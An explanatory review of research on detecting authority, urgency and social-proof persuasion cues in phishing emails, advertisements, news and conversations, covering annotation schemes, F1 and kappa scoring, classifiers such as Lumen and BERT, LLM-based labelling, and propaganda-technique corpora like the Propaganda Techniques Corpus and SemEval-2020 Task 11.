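# Detecting Authority, Urgency and Social-Proof Tactics in Conversation, and What Propaganda Datasets Contribute

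## The three tactics and what it means to detect them

An influence tactic is language meant to get someone to believe or do something through a mental shortcut. A seller might mention that the neighbours have already signed up, or a doctor might begin with "in my professional opinion". Researchers in computer security and language processing build software that finds these tactics in text. Much of their work has dealt with single documents, especially news articles and phishing emails (messages from someone posing as a trustworthy sender to get passwords or money). More recently, they have begun to study conversations, where a scammer, salesperson or chatbot has many turns to influence someone. Much of the field takes its categories from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini.

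### Cialdini's principles

Cialdini wanted to know why people say yes to requests, and he thought experiments on college students gave only part of the answer. So for nearly three years he also answered newspaper advertisements for sales trainees, hiding who he was, and learned the methods of companies that sold encyclopedias or vacuum cleaners. In *Influence*, he sorted most of the tactics he had met into six categories, each based on one psychological principle: reciprocation (people return favours), consistency (they stick to their commitments), liking, authority, social proof and scarcity. The book came out in 1984, as Luttrell notes on his podcast *Opinion Science*. An expanded edition in May 2021 added a seventh principle, unity, the pull of a shared identity, which has a 73-page chapter according to ThinkAdvisor's *The 'Godfather of Influence' Has a New Way to Be More Persuasive* (2021).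 Detection studies have mostly used the original six principles.

The same explanation applies to all of them. Nobody has time to examine every decision carefully, so people rely on a single feature that is usually a good guide. For example, they trust an expert because experts are usually right, or choose a busy restaurant because busy restaurants are usually good. People use these shortcuts because they are mostly reliable, and others can exploit that reliance.

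**Authority** means using the standing of an expert, official or institution to persuade, including by posing as one, as in "The tax office requires this form." Cialdini's *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (2001) describes a hospital where stroke patients kept abandoning their exercises at home. After the therapy director hung her staff's diplomas on the walls, compliance rose by 34%. Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion* mentions that people more readily give a stranger change for a parking meter if the stranger is wearing a uniform. In text, the writer has to signal authority with a name, a job title or a letterhead instead.

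**Social proof** is the tactic of pointing to what many people, or similar people, do or believe, as in "most of our customers choose the annual plan". Cialdini cites a door-to-door charity appeal in which researchers showed residents of Columbia, South Carolina, a list of neighbours who had already given. Residents were more likely to donate when the list was longer. Similarity also matters. New Yorkers were highly likely to try to return a lost wallet when they learned that another New Yorker had already tried, but learning that a foreigner had tried made no difference.

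**Urgency** is the tactic of pressing for action before a deadline, as in "reply by noon or we give the room to someone else." Cialdini's book covers it in the chapter on scarcity, as a relative of the "only five left" tactic, rather than as a separate principle. People who label text have generally also grouped urgency with scarcity. *Lumen* (Shi, Silva and colleagues, 2021), a system for finding influence cues, uses one label for "Scarcity/Urgency/Opportunity". *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (Khadka, Barkat Ullah and colleagues, 2024) illustrates scarcity with an email that threatens to cut off the reader's account unless they reply within 12 hours.

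Urgency only partly fits Cialdini's principle of scarcity. A limited offer makes a thing look more valuable, whereas a threat to close an account confronts the reader with a loss and leaves no time to check. Cialdini partly accounts for such threats, since he holds that people feel a prospective loss more keenly than an equal gain. But a "scarcity" label covers both the last convertible in the state and the 12-hour ultimatum, so a detector's score on scarcity does not measure how well it detects urgency. Some studies code urgency separately. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) treats urgency and authority as separate cues, and reports average susceptibility of 0.695 for emails with urgency and 0.529 for those without. The test it reports, Levene's, compares the spread of two groups rather than their averages, so the gap is better read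 as a description than as a proven effect. Other lists leave scarcity out, such as the one by Ferreira and Teles, which Khadka and colleagues describe as having five headings.

### Cue, falsehood and manipulation

Either a bank or a thief might send this text message: "We have noticed an unusual payment from your account. Call us within the hour to stop it." Whoever sends it, the message contains cues of authority and urgency. Cues are the words or features that an annotator or a model takes as signs of a tactic. Whether the message is false depends on facts it doesn't contain, such as who sent it and whether the payment exists. Cialdini found that salesroom claims about short supply were likewise sometimes true and sometimes "wholly false". A detector that reads only the words can find the cues, but it needs other information to tell whether the message is false, perhaps the sender's address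 or a call to the bank.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, and it does not always require a lie. Cialdini's brother Richard paid his way through college by reselling used cars, and he gave every interested caller the same appointment time. When a second buyer arrived, Richard asked him to wait because the first had been there before him. Fact-checking would not have caught the tactic, because what Richard said was true and the first buyer really did risk losing the car to a rival. Yet Richard had arranged the scene so that the first buyer would stop weighing the car's merits and grab it. Conversely, a fake deadline is false and an attempt at manipulation, but it manipulates nobody if the reader recognises it and deletes the message.

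Cialdini objects to these tactics only when the evidence is fake. He counts an advertiser who truthfully calls a toothpaste the best-selling brand as an ally of the shopper, and one who hires actors to pose as satisfied customers as an enemy. By that standard, using a cue is not wrong in itself, and cues appear in plenty of text that nobody would call a scam. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) looked for Cialdini's principles in 28 chatbot answers to questions about religion and found authority in 17 and social proof in 9, mostly in mild forms, and scarcity in none. A detector that flagged every authority cue would flag most of those answers, as well as every letter from a hospital. Shi and colleagues state that their system does not aim to distinguish deceptive text from benign text.

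A cue also doesn't show that anyone was influenced. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) notes that the effects of authority and urgency vary across populations and work settings, and Khadka and colleagues' survey includes one study in which social proof was the most effective principle and others in which it was among the least. The same cue can also affect readers in opposite ways. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 701 responses to phishing emails written by language models. Among the comments that took a positive or negative view of urgency or pressure, 52.4% were positive. Some readers thought a deadline made the email realistic, while others thought it showed the email was phishing. Replies may not reveal influence either. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) simulated networks of language-model agents, some with instructions to persuade the rest, and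 measured each agent's stance after every round. The agents being persuaded rarely expressed their measured shifts in stance in words. People may differ from simulated agents, but a transcript is at best indirect evidence of how a conversation affected someone.

### What gets a label

Even the narrow task of finding cues comes in several forms. Take an invented phishing message:

> This is the payroll office. Most of your team have already confirmed their bank details. Please confirm yours by 5 p.m. today, or your salary will be late.

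If the unit is the whole document and the scheme allows several labels, the message gets authority, social proof and urgency. If the scheme allows only one label, the annotator has to pick, probably urgency, and the record loses the other two. A third option is to label spans, a span being the exact stretch of text that carries the label:

| Span | Label |
|---|---|
| "Payroll office here" | authority |
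| "Most of your team have already confirmed their bank details" | social proof |
| "by 5 p.m. today, or your salary will be late" | urgency |

Span labels show a reader where to look, but they also give annotators more to disagree about. One annotator might end the urgency span at "today" and treat the late salary as a different kind of threat. Whoever scores the detector then has to decide how much credit to give a partial overlap.

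If the same approach happens over chat, with the employee answering after each sentence, the natural unit to label is the turn, which is one speaker's contribution before the other replies. At ten to five, the supposed payroll officer might write "Still waiting for yours". That turn names no deadline, so an annotator who sees it alone may well leave it unlabeled, while one who has read the earlier turns will mark it as urgency. A turn-level dataset therefore needs documentation of how much of the history its annotators saw, and a detector needs the same history for a fair comparison. Finally, a single label can cover the entire conversation. That is enough for sorting finished cases, but it doesn't show when a warning would have helped.

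Whatever the unit, someone has to decide when a tactic counts as present. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) had four judges read 517 persuasive answers written by language models and mark each of the six principles as present or absent. A principle counted as present only if at least three judges marked it. A stricter or looser rule would have produced different labels for the same texts.

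### How to read the scores

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are right. Recall is the share of the real cases that it finds. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall and poor precision, and a very timid one can have the opposite, so researchers usually report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector needs both to be high to get a good score. There are two common ways to combine results across several labels. Micro-F1 pools all the hits, false alarms and misses and computes one score from the totals. Macro-F1 computes a score for each label and takes the plain average, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

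The difference can be large. Imagine 1,000 messages, of which 600 contain authority, 300 urgency and 20 social proof, and a detector with these results:

| Label | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 540 | 60 | 60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Urgency | 240 | 60 | 60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Social proof | 1 | 4 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

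Micro-F1 is 0.86, but macro-F1 is only 0.59. The detector is close to useless on social proof, and micro-F1 barely reflects this. If the detector never flagged social proof, its micro-F1 would rise very slightly, because removing the four false alarms would outweigh losing the single hit.

A tactic's base rate, meaning how common it is in the material before any detector is applied, depends on the kind of text. *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) reports a hand-coding of 200 phishing emails that found authority in 116 of them but so little social proof (1.10% of the content) that the study draws no conclusions about it. In the persuasive answers that Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues studied, social proof was the most common principle, present in 59%, with authority in 45.6% and scarcity in only 8.3%. The 1.10% is a share of text and the 59% a share of answers, so they can't be compared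 directly, but authority was clearly more common than social proof in the emails and less common in the answers.

Base rates also decide what an alarm is worth. Say a detector catches 90% of scam messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On a test set of 1,000 messages, half of them scams, it produces 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, a precision of 0.95. Move it to an inbox where one message in a hundred is a scam. Among 10,000 messages it now catches 90 scams and flags 495 honest messages, and precision falls to 0.15. Nothing about the detector has changed. (In a conversation every further turn is another chance of a false alarm.)

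All these scores take the human labels as correct, and people disagree. Researchers measure inter-annotator agreement, often with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators check 100 messages for social proof. Each marks five, but they have only two in common. They agree on 94 messages, 92 of which neither marked. If each had marked five messages at random, they would agree on about 90.5% of messages. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37, which is weak. Critics call kappa overly conservative, so Shi and colleagues report another index alongside it. For rare tactics, though, the raw percentage is more misleading than kappa because most of it comes from messages that neither annotator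 marked.

### Three ways to build a detector

The oldest approach uses word lists and other hand-made features. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a widely used program, sorts words into categories such as anger, money or time and calculates the share of a text in each. Researchers then feed those shares, perhaps with a count of exclamation marks, into a simple statistical classifier. Shi and colleagues use the time category as a sign of scarcity. On a home-made list of time words that included "today" and "late", the 26-word payroll message would score 2 out of 26, about 8%. Anyone can check which words produced that score, but a lunch invitation for today that apologizes for the late notice might score just as high. Authority is even harder to capture in a word list, because a message can invoke almost any employer, ministry or bank.

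A fine-tuned classifier starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Researchers train it further on labelled examples, adjusting its weights until its outputs come close to the annotators' labels. For whole messages, it typically gives each label a score between 0 and 1 and applies the label if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold usually increases precision and lowers recall. For spans, it makes a prediction for every word or word fragment. The model can learn that "payroll office here" is a claim to authority even though none of the words is unusual. But it learns whatever separates the examples it was given. If most of the urgent messages in the training set are about bank accounts, it may treat the word "account" as a sign of urgency and do worse on a romance scam. Twenty examples of social proof are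 also very few to learn from.

The third way is to give a general language model the definitions and ask it to label the text. When the prompt has instructions but no worked examples, this is called zero-shot labelling. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) prints such a prompt for GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. The prompt tells the model to act as a psychologist specialising in persuasion, lists named strategies with a short explanation of each, and supplies the text to classify. It sensibly includes "No Strategy" and "Other" as options, so the model doesn't have to assign a named strategy to every text. This method needs no training set, and researchers can change the labelling scheme by editing the prompt. They still need human labels to check the results against, and the results depend heavily on how the definitions are worded. The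 prompt explains authority as "You are a well-respected authority in your field", which describes a writer who poses as an expert. It doesn't specify whether a text that quotes a doctor other than the writer also counts.

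## Cialdini's principles labelled in phishing emails, advertisements and news

The codebook that Shi and colleagues wrote for *Lumen* counts quoting a doctor as authority. Its examples include "Autopsy says" and "Fox & Friends hosts declare", and the definition also covers banks, judges and invented companies. This definition affects most of their results, because they apply the same labels to phishing emails and news articles.

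### The texts and the coders

The collection began with 3,059 short English texts. About a third were deceptive: 460 phishing emails, 130 articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated fake, and 492 Facebook advertisements that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, aimed at Americans around the 2016 election. Another third came from outlets with a political slant, and the rest from mainstream ones such as Reuters and NPR. Shi and colleagues call the slanted outlets "hyperpartisan", which is too strong a word for a left-leaning group that includes *People* and *The New Yorker*. After they removed texts under ten words, 2,771 remained.

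Nine undergraduates marked each label as present or absent for the text as a whole. They practised on batches of 20 and 40 texts, discussed the results, and then all labelled the same 260 texts. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.90 depending on the label, and raw agreement from 66% to 99%. Shi and colleagues don't report figures for each label, so kappa for authority could be as low as 0.40 or as high as 0.90. The students then divided up the remaining texts, so roughly nine texts in ten have labels from only one student.

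Some of the disagreement probably comes from the codebook. It gives Cialdini's usual definition of social proof, but one of its two examples, "More riots are coming this summer", gives readers no reason to copy anyone. Warnings and scoldings are a subcategory of social proof, with the same two examples. Scarcity, urgency and opportunity share one label. The only example of urgency is "Is it time to call out the national guard?", and an invitation to click for live updates counts as an opportunity. Neither mentions a deadline, so the scarcity label in this dataset is much broader than urgency.

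### From text to prediction

*Lumen* turns each text into about twenty numbers and predicts the labels from those alone. Ten come from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur in the same texts and estimates how much of each text belongs to each of ten topics. An email about a frozen account might be 80% one topic, with the rest spread over the others. Seven more are the shares of words in the LIWC categories for time, money, reward, risk, anxiety, anger and sadness. VADER, a sentiment program that scores emotional words and applies a few rules, supplies measures of positive and negative emotion.

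These numbers go into a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees (200 in this case). Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, for instance whether the first topic makes up more than 30% of the text, and then whether more than 2% of the words are about money. The trees learn from different random samples of the labelled texts, and the forest combines their votes. Shi and colleagues split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They scored whole texts, over all the labels together:

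| System | Micro-F1 (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Lumen* (random forest) | 69.23 | 58.30 |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 69.48 | 64.20 |
| Topic model trained on the labels | 60.55 | 52.35 |
| Coin flips | 46.80 | 43.55 |

The recurrent network processes the words in order instead of reducing them to summary numbers. It ties with *Lumen* on micro-F1 but is six points ahead on macro-F1, so it probably does better on the rarer labels. Shi and colleagues give no scores for separate principles, and the overall figures are a poor guide to performance on any one of them. Authority is so common in the collection (71% of texts) that a program that flagged it in every text would get an F1 of 0.83 on that label.

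Shi and colleagues still favour the random forest because it shows which inputs matter. The most important input was the topic whose leading words are "account, bank, security, time", followed by positive and negative sentiment, then a topic about company profits and one about politics and the police. None of these is a tactic, and the forest seems largely to have learned to recognise the kind of text, which predicts the labels fairly well as long as new texts come from the same sources. The time category, which they had picked as a sign of scarcity, was a poor one. Time words made up 5.84% of the average text labelled with scarcity and 6.68% of the average text labelled with authority, perhaps because news articles are full of dates.

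### How often each principle appears

The hand labels are more informative than the classifier. The share of texts with each label varied enormously, even among the three deceptive groups:

| Label | Phishing emails | Russian advertisements | Fake news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 45% | 32% | 92% |
| Scarcity, urgency or opportunity | 65% | 24% | 3% |
| Liking | 27% | 41% | 5% |
| Reciprocation | 8% | 10% | 0% |
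| Call to action | 80% | 40% | 33% |

In mainstream news, authority appeared in 88% of texts and social proof in only 7%. Reporters attribute what they write to officials and experts, and the codebook gives them the same label as a thief who poses as a bank. (Datasets of propaganda techniques, which also draw on news, use longer lists of labels.)

These base rates make authority useless as a warning sign here. In a mix of half phishing emails and half mainstream news, a text with an authority cue has a 45 / (45 + 88), or 34%, chance of being phishing, down from 50% without knowing about the cue. Scarcity is a better warning sign. It appears in 27% of the left-leaning news texts, so in a mix of half those texts and half phishing emails, a scarcity cue raises the chance of phishing from 50% to 71%. But if one text in a hundred is phishing, the same cue raises the chance only to 2.4%.

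Even this probably overstates how well scarcity identifies phishing, because the collection contains no honest emails. A shop's newsletter about a sale that ends on Sunday would also be labelled as scarcity. A fairer test would compare phishing with the emails it imitates, and *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius, Parsons and colleagues, 2015) came close to one. Its spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to their targets, were genuine university emails with only the link changed. The 121 students judged the link safe 77% of the time in the genuine emails and 71% of the time in the fakes. A detector that relied on cues in the wording would have done no better, since the wording was the same.

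How common a tactic looks also depends on the coding scheme. *Persuasion and Phishing* found scarcity in only 34% of its 200 phishing emails, about half the share in *Lumen*. *Persuasion and Phishing* treats scarcity as one of four kinds of "distraction", alongside strong emotion and overloading the reader, so its coders probably assigned to those other categories some emails that Shi and colleagues' students would have marked as scarcity.

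### Predicting which emails get clicks

Van der Heijden and Allodi (2019), in *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks*, started from emails already reported as phishing and asked whether the wording could predict how many people would click. If it could, a security team could take down the most dangerous sites first. They did not try to tell phishing from honest messages, because both use the same principles.

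The researchers worked with a European financial company that has more than 8 million customers. In 2018, customers forwarded 115,698 suspicious messages to the company. Removing stray text messages and attacks on other companies left about 81,000, and merging near-duplicates left 1,717 different emails, of which 1,281 had a suspicious link. One author labelled 99 of these for Cialdini's six principles, and the other independently relabelled 20 of them using machine translations.

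They trained a topic model on the 99 emails that ties words to principles, the same type as in the third row of the *Lumen* score table. In cross-validation it had a micro-F1 of 0.760 and a macro-F1 of 0.725 for whole emails. Those scores are higher than *Lumen*'s, but Shi and colleagues rightly warn against comparing F1 across different set-ups, and the 99 emails have a narrow vocabulary because they all imitate one company. The model associated "european" and "regulate" with authority, and "direct" and "debit" with scarcity. These words fit a scam printed in the paper, which told customers to replace their debit cards under new European rules or pay a charge after a certain date. "Debit" seems unlikely to indicate scarcity in a message from a fake employer.

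Counting clicks took some detective work. Fake banking sites often load logos and forms from the real company's servers, so the company could count visits to them. Van der Heijden and Allodi traced those visits back to reported emails and ended up with 38 emails to model:

log(expected clicks) = α + β₁ × (trigger words for each principle) + β₂ × (distance of the sender's domain from the real one)

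Trigger words are those the topic model links to a principle, and each principle has its own coefficient. The coefficient for scarcity was 0.02, so each extra trigger word was associated with about 2% more clicks, and ten with about 22% more. The coefficient was slightly positive for consistency, slightly negative for reciprocity and 0.00 for authority. Each character by which the sender's domain differed from the genuine one was associated with about 10% fewer clicks, enough to offset about five scarcity words.

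The estimates are imprecise. When van der Heijden and Allodi refitted the full model on thousands of random resamples of the data, the 95% interval for every principle included or touched zero, and the interval for social proof ran from −0.18 to 0.37. They advise against reading the coefficients in absolute terms. They also could not know how many people received each email, and a widely sent email will get more clicks whatever its wording. They argue that only very large differences in circulation would distort the results. They then used the model to predict clicks for up to 334 emails with no recorded visits. It predicted 50 to 55 clicks for a typical email and around 100 for a few, but there were no real counts to check these against. Ranking attacks by their wording is a sensible idea, but 38 emails are too few to show that it works.

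### Fine-tuning and prompting

Newer systems take the full text as input rather than a summary of its words. In *How vulnerable are you?*, Chatterjee and Basu (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to give each advertisement or company tweet exactly one label, either one of Cialdini's six principles or "ordinary sentence". They report 87.5% accuracy on held-out data, and 78% for the best model in a comparison of several variants. A close variant of that best model had an F1 of 0.78 for scarcity, 0.61 for authority and 0.40 for social proof.

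Those numbers may not measure how well a classifier detects Cialdini's principles, because it can learn to reproduce the dataset's labels without detecting them. Chatterjee and Basu labelled 735 texts by hand, trained a first model on them and ran it on tweets. They checked and kept the predictions it made with more than 95% confidence and discarded the rest, so the tweets they added were ones the model already found easy. Their conventions count a message about a sponsorship as authority. The dataset also labels a tweet asking Alexa to play a Lady Gaga song as authority, and an apology for a late order as scarcity.

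In *In-context learning for the classification of manipulation techniques in phishing emails*, Dalmiere, Auriol and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to classify emails instead of training a classifier. Unlike zero-shot labelling, in-context learning includes a few labelled examples in the prompt. For each of 40 techniques, they gave the model a definition, some example emails and the email to classify, and asked for a yes or a no. The real emails came from Signal Spam, a French organisation that collects reports of phishing. The examples were drawn from 284 of these emails, plus 81 synthetic ones for techniques that were rare or missing. The test set was another 100 emails, so the model made 4,000 yes-or-no decisions.

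The headline result is an average accuracy of 0.76 over the 21 techniques that appeared often enough to analyse, with common techniques weighted more heavily. For authority and urgency it is a misleading number. The last column below is the accuracy of a program that always answers no:

| Technique | Emails containing it (of 100) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
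| Authority | 7 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Scarcity | 15 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Time pressure | 17 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o-mini found most of the real cases but raised far too many false alarms. It labelled 27 emails as using authority, and the human expert agreed on five. It did much better on flattery (F1 of 0.89) and appeals to curiosity (0.84), which were common in these emails. The two techniques closest to social proof, "social pressure" and "group thinking", never appeared in the test set, so the study gives no evidence about detecting them. The study usefully scores time pressure separately from scarcity.

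Only 7% of these emails were labelled as using authority, compared with 45% in *Lumen* and 58% in *Persuasion and Phishing*. French phishing may differ, but the list of techniques probably explains much of the gap, because it separates authority from imitating a company's name or web address ("semantic attack", 26 emails) and from giving contact details to look legitimate (68 emails). Many of GPT-4o-mini's false alarms on authority might have been correct under a broader codebook.

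The reference labels may also be biased towards GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the test set before a single expert reviewed its answers. Reviewers tend to let doubtful answers stand, which would raise the model's score. This may help explain why GPT-4o-mini came first of nine models with 0.76, while the larger GPT-4o came last with 0.53. Dalmiere and colleagues, who ran the comparison, suggest that the smaller model suits narrow instructions better. Newer models have since replaced all nine, so these scores are not a reliable guide to what current models can do.

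### Which principle works on recipients

Experiments disagree about which principle makes phishing most effective, so they don't give a detector a single principle to concentrate on. Wright, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Influence Techniques in Phishing Attacks*, tested more than 2,000 people and, by Shi and colleagues' account, got the most responses with liking and the fewest with authority. A year later, Halevi and colleagues found authority the most effective. Butavicius and colleagues also found this, and the students they tested were best at spotting phishing emails that used social proof. *Social Engineering and Organisational Dependencies in Phishing Attacks* reports a simulated attack on 56,000 employees of a multinational financial company, in which social proof was the most effective, ahead of authority and scarcity. De Bona and Paci, whom Khadka and colleagues include in their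 survey, found employees more vulnerable to urgency than to authority. Lawall (2025), in *Quantifying Persuasion*, analysed 300 phishing samples and found that scarcity was the most frequent principle but did not significantly predict success, whereas liking and authority did.

Butavicius and colleagues asked students in a laboratory to rate how safe a link was, while other researchers sent fake phishing emails to people's real inboxes and counted responses. The inbox method is more realistic, but it doesn't measure how the same people treat genuine emails, so it can't separate those who are good at spotting fakes from those who distrust everything. This difference in method can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Wright and Halevi both used real inboxes and still reached opposite conclusions about authority.

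A more basic problem is that many experiments use very few emails. Butavicius and colleagues showed each student twelve, one for every combination of three email types (genuine, phishing and spear-phishing) and four treatments (authority, scarcity, social proof and no tactic). The result for authority therefore rests on three emails, and some other feature of those three could have produced it. Authority emails did not score significantly higher than emails with no tactic, and among the ordinary phishing emails, students rated the one without a tactic safest. Each of the 56,000 employees received one of five emails, all offering cheap restaurant meals. Hearing that colleagues have taken up a dinner discount is a good reason to click, but a similar claim might add little to a message about a blocked account.

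A principle's effect also depends on the setting. Van der Heijden and Allodi suggest that authority had no visible effect in their data because a bank already has plenty of it, so mentioning European law adds little. Age may matter too, since Oliveira and colleagues found younger adults most susceptible to scarcity and older adults to reciprocation. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on who falls for phishing, suggests that heavy use of one principle may put readers on guard. It reports that people are more likely to classify an email as phishing when it uses authority or scarcity. AI agents that handle email may react similarly, since those in *AgentPhishing* (2026) missed slightly fewer phishing emails when authority or urgency cues were present, although the association was weak. *SoK* also reports that phishing emails came to use more scarcity and less social proof between 2010 and 2015,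 so a ranking from 2014 may describe readers who had seen a different mix of tactics.

Khadka and colleagues add that the field has no standard way of coding the principles, that control groups are often missing and that most participants come from universities. They also found little work on combinations of principles, although real emails usually contain several. In *Lumen*, 29% of texts had two principles and another 23% had three.

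Some principles are also hard to use in a single email. Butavicius and colleagues left out reciprocation, consistency and liking because these depend more on a continuing relationship, which the students in their study did not have with the senders. Shi and colleagues found reciprocation in only 5% of their texts and offer a similar explanation, that the writer must give something first and ask for something later. A scammer who chats with someone for weeks has time to do both.

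## Propaganda-technique datasets built from news articles

The *Lumen* labels apply to a whole text, so they can't show which sentence of an article appeals to authority. Until 2019, propaganda researchers also mostly labelled whole articles, and often used an even coarser label, that of the outlet that published the article. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues pointed out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) that propagandistic outlets run neutral stories to look credible, and that respected outlets sometimes push an agenda. So they labelled the exact words that used a propaganda technique, which they defined as one of a fixed list of rhetorical devices, such as loaded language or name calling.

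### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

The corpus has 451 articles from 48 news outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, had classed 13 of the outlets as propagandistic, and these supplied 372 of the articles. *Freedom Outpost* alone supplied 133, and together with *Frontpage Magazine* and *SHTFplan* it accounts for more than half the corpus. A model trained on these articles may therefore learn features specific to a few websites as well as the propaganda techniques.

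Da San Martino and colleagues drew their labels from earlier lists of propaganda techniques, including one from 1939 with seven techniques and Wikipedia's, which had 69. They kept 18 that occur in journalism and that an annotator can judge from the text alone. This excluded card stacking (presenting only the facts that favour one side), because an annotator would have to compare the article with other sources to notice what was missing.

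The rule makes the work feasible, since nobody has to fact-check 451 articles, but it is hard to follow strictly. The list includes exaggeration and minimisation, which means making something seem larger or smaller than it is. A later paper on the same techniques gives the example of Donald Trump saying that the coronavirus risk to Americans "remains very low". An annotator can call that minimisation only if she already knows something about the risk. Similarly, to label causal oversimplification, she has to know what the other causes were.

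Two of the 18 techniques come close to authority and social proof. An appeal to authority claims that something is true because an authority said so, with no other evidence. The label also covers endorsements from people with no expertise, such as an example in the annotators' instructions where Serena Williams praises American foreign policy. The technique is still much narrower than authority in *Lumen*, where "Autopsy says" was enough, and the annotators found only 169 cases in the 451 articles. Bandwagon means urging people to do something because "everyone else is taking the same action". Its 17 cases include a tweet arguing that the US should stop treating Hamas as a terrorist group because the EU had done so. None of the 18 techniques corresponds to urgency. An appeal to fear or a black-and-white fallacy such as "There is no alternative to war" can press readers to act, but neither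 has to involve a deadline.

Da San Martino and colleagues first considered paying members of the public to label the articles, but in early experiments people tended not to see propaganda in texts they agreed with. The researchers instead hired professional annotators from the company A Data Pro and gave them definitions, a flowchart and an instruction to mark the shortest stretch of text that contained the technique.

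Even the professional annotators agreed poorly at first, with four of them reaching a gamma of only 0.31 on six trial articles. Gamma measures agreement when annotators choose both the boundaries of a span and its label, and 1 means a perfect match. Da San Martino and colleagues therefore added a second stage. Two annotators labelled each article independently, then met with a consolidator to discuss every label and settle on a final version. Two such teams annotated the articles, which took 395 working hours in total.

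Before those meetings, agreement between annotators (gamma) was 0.24 for one team and 0.28 for the other. They usually disagreed because one had overlooked a span that the other had marked, and seldom because they had labeled the same words differently. The teams kept 5,921 of the 11,122 labels that only one annotator had given. The finished corpus has 7,485 labels, so most of them seem to have come from one person's first reading. When a detector misses a span in this corpus, a trained professional has often missed it too.

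### Scoring a partial match

With spans of such uncertain extent, it would be harsh to count a prediction as wrong because it is one word too short. Da San Martino and colleagues give partial credit in proportion to the overlap, measured in characters:

precision = average, over the detector's spans, of (overlap / length of the detector's span)

recall = average, over the annotators' spans, of (overlap / length of the annotators' span)

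An overlap counts only if the two spans have the same label. Take an invented sentence: "Most of the town has already given money, and only a coward would refuse." Suppose the annotators marked two spans and a detector found part of one and slightly too much of the other:

| Annotators' span | Detector's span | Overlap | Share of detector's span | Share of annotators' span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
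| "Most of the town has already given money" (bandwagon, 40 characters) | "Most of the town" (bandwagon, 16) | 16 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| "coward" (name calling, 6) | "a coward" (name calling, 8) | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Precision is the average of 1.00 and 0.75, or about 0.88. Recall is the average of 0.40 and 1.00, or 0.70, and F1 is 0.78. If the detector had labeled "a coward" as loaded language instead, that row would have scored zero and F1 would have dropped to 0.29. That mistake is understandable, since calling someone a coward is both loaded language and name calling, but the formula scores all wrong labels the same way.

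The best model in the 2019 paper had an F1 of 0.39 on 101 test articles when only the spans had to match, and 0.23 when the labels had to match too. It was a fine-tuned version of BERT that Da San Martino and colleagues call a multi-granularity network. One part of it estimates how likely a sentence is to contain any technique, and that estimate scales the word-by-word predictions. When the estimate is very low, the model flags nothing in the sentence. On the simpler task of deciding whether a sentence contained any technique, a variant of the same model reached an F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for answering yes to every sentence.

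### Thirteen examples of bandwagon

Later in 2019 the corpus became the basis of a shared task, a competition in which research teams build systems for the same data. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and Nakov, 2019) gives the label counts for the 350 training articles. Loaded language had 2,115 cases and name calling 1,085, together more than half of all the labels. Appeal to authority had 116 cases, or 1.9%, and bandwagon had 13, or 0.2%. The development set, used to try out systems before the final test, had only three cases of bandwagon among 845 labels, so a team could ignore the technique with little effect on its score.

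*Fine-Tuned Neural Models for Propaganda Detection at the Sentence and Fragment levels* (Alhindi, Pfeiffer and Muresan, 2019) describes a system that came fifth of eleven at finding propaganda spans and naming the technique in each. The system was a recurrent network that also checked each word against a dictionary of categories such as vulgar words and ethnic slurs. Its F1 was 0.13 over the whole test set and 0 on bandwagon. On appeal to authority, it scored 0.21 in the test set and 0 in the development set, although the development set had 50 cases. Dictionary features of this kind probably help most with insults. Appeals to authority are also long, averaging 131 characters in the original corpus, more than five times the average for loaded language.

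The winning team's F1 was only 0.25, and the organisers decided that they were asking for too much at once.

### SemEval-2020 Task 11

The next competition was part of SemEval, a long-running series of shared tasks in language processing. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes an enlarged corpus of 536 articles from mid-2017 to early 2019, with 8,981 labelled snippets. The test set consisted of 90 new articles. At least three experts who had not done the original labelling reviewed and corrected the labels on these articles.

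The paper gives an average gamma of 0.6, which compares each annotator's first attempt with the final labels that the same annotator had helped to decide. It is the average of the corresponding figures in the 2019 paper. It therefore doesn't show an improvement on 0.24 and 0.28, and agreement between two people working independently was still much lower than 0.6.

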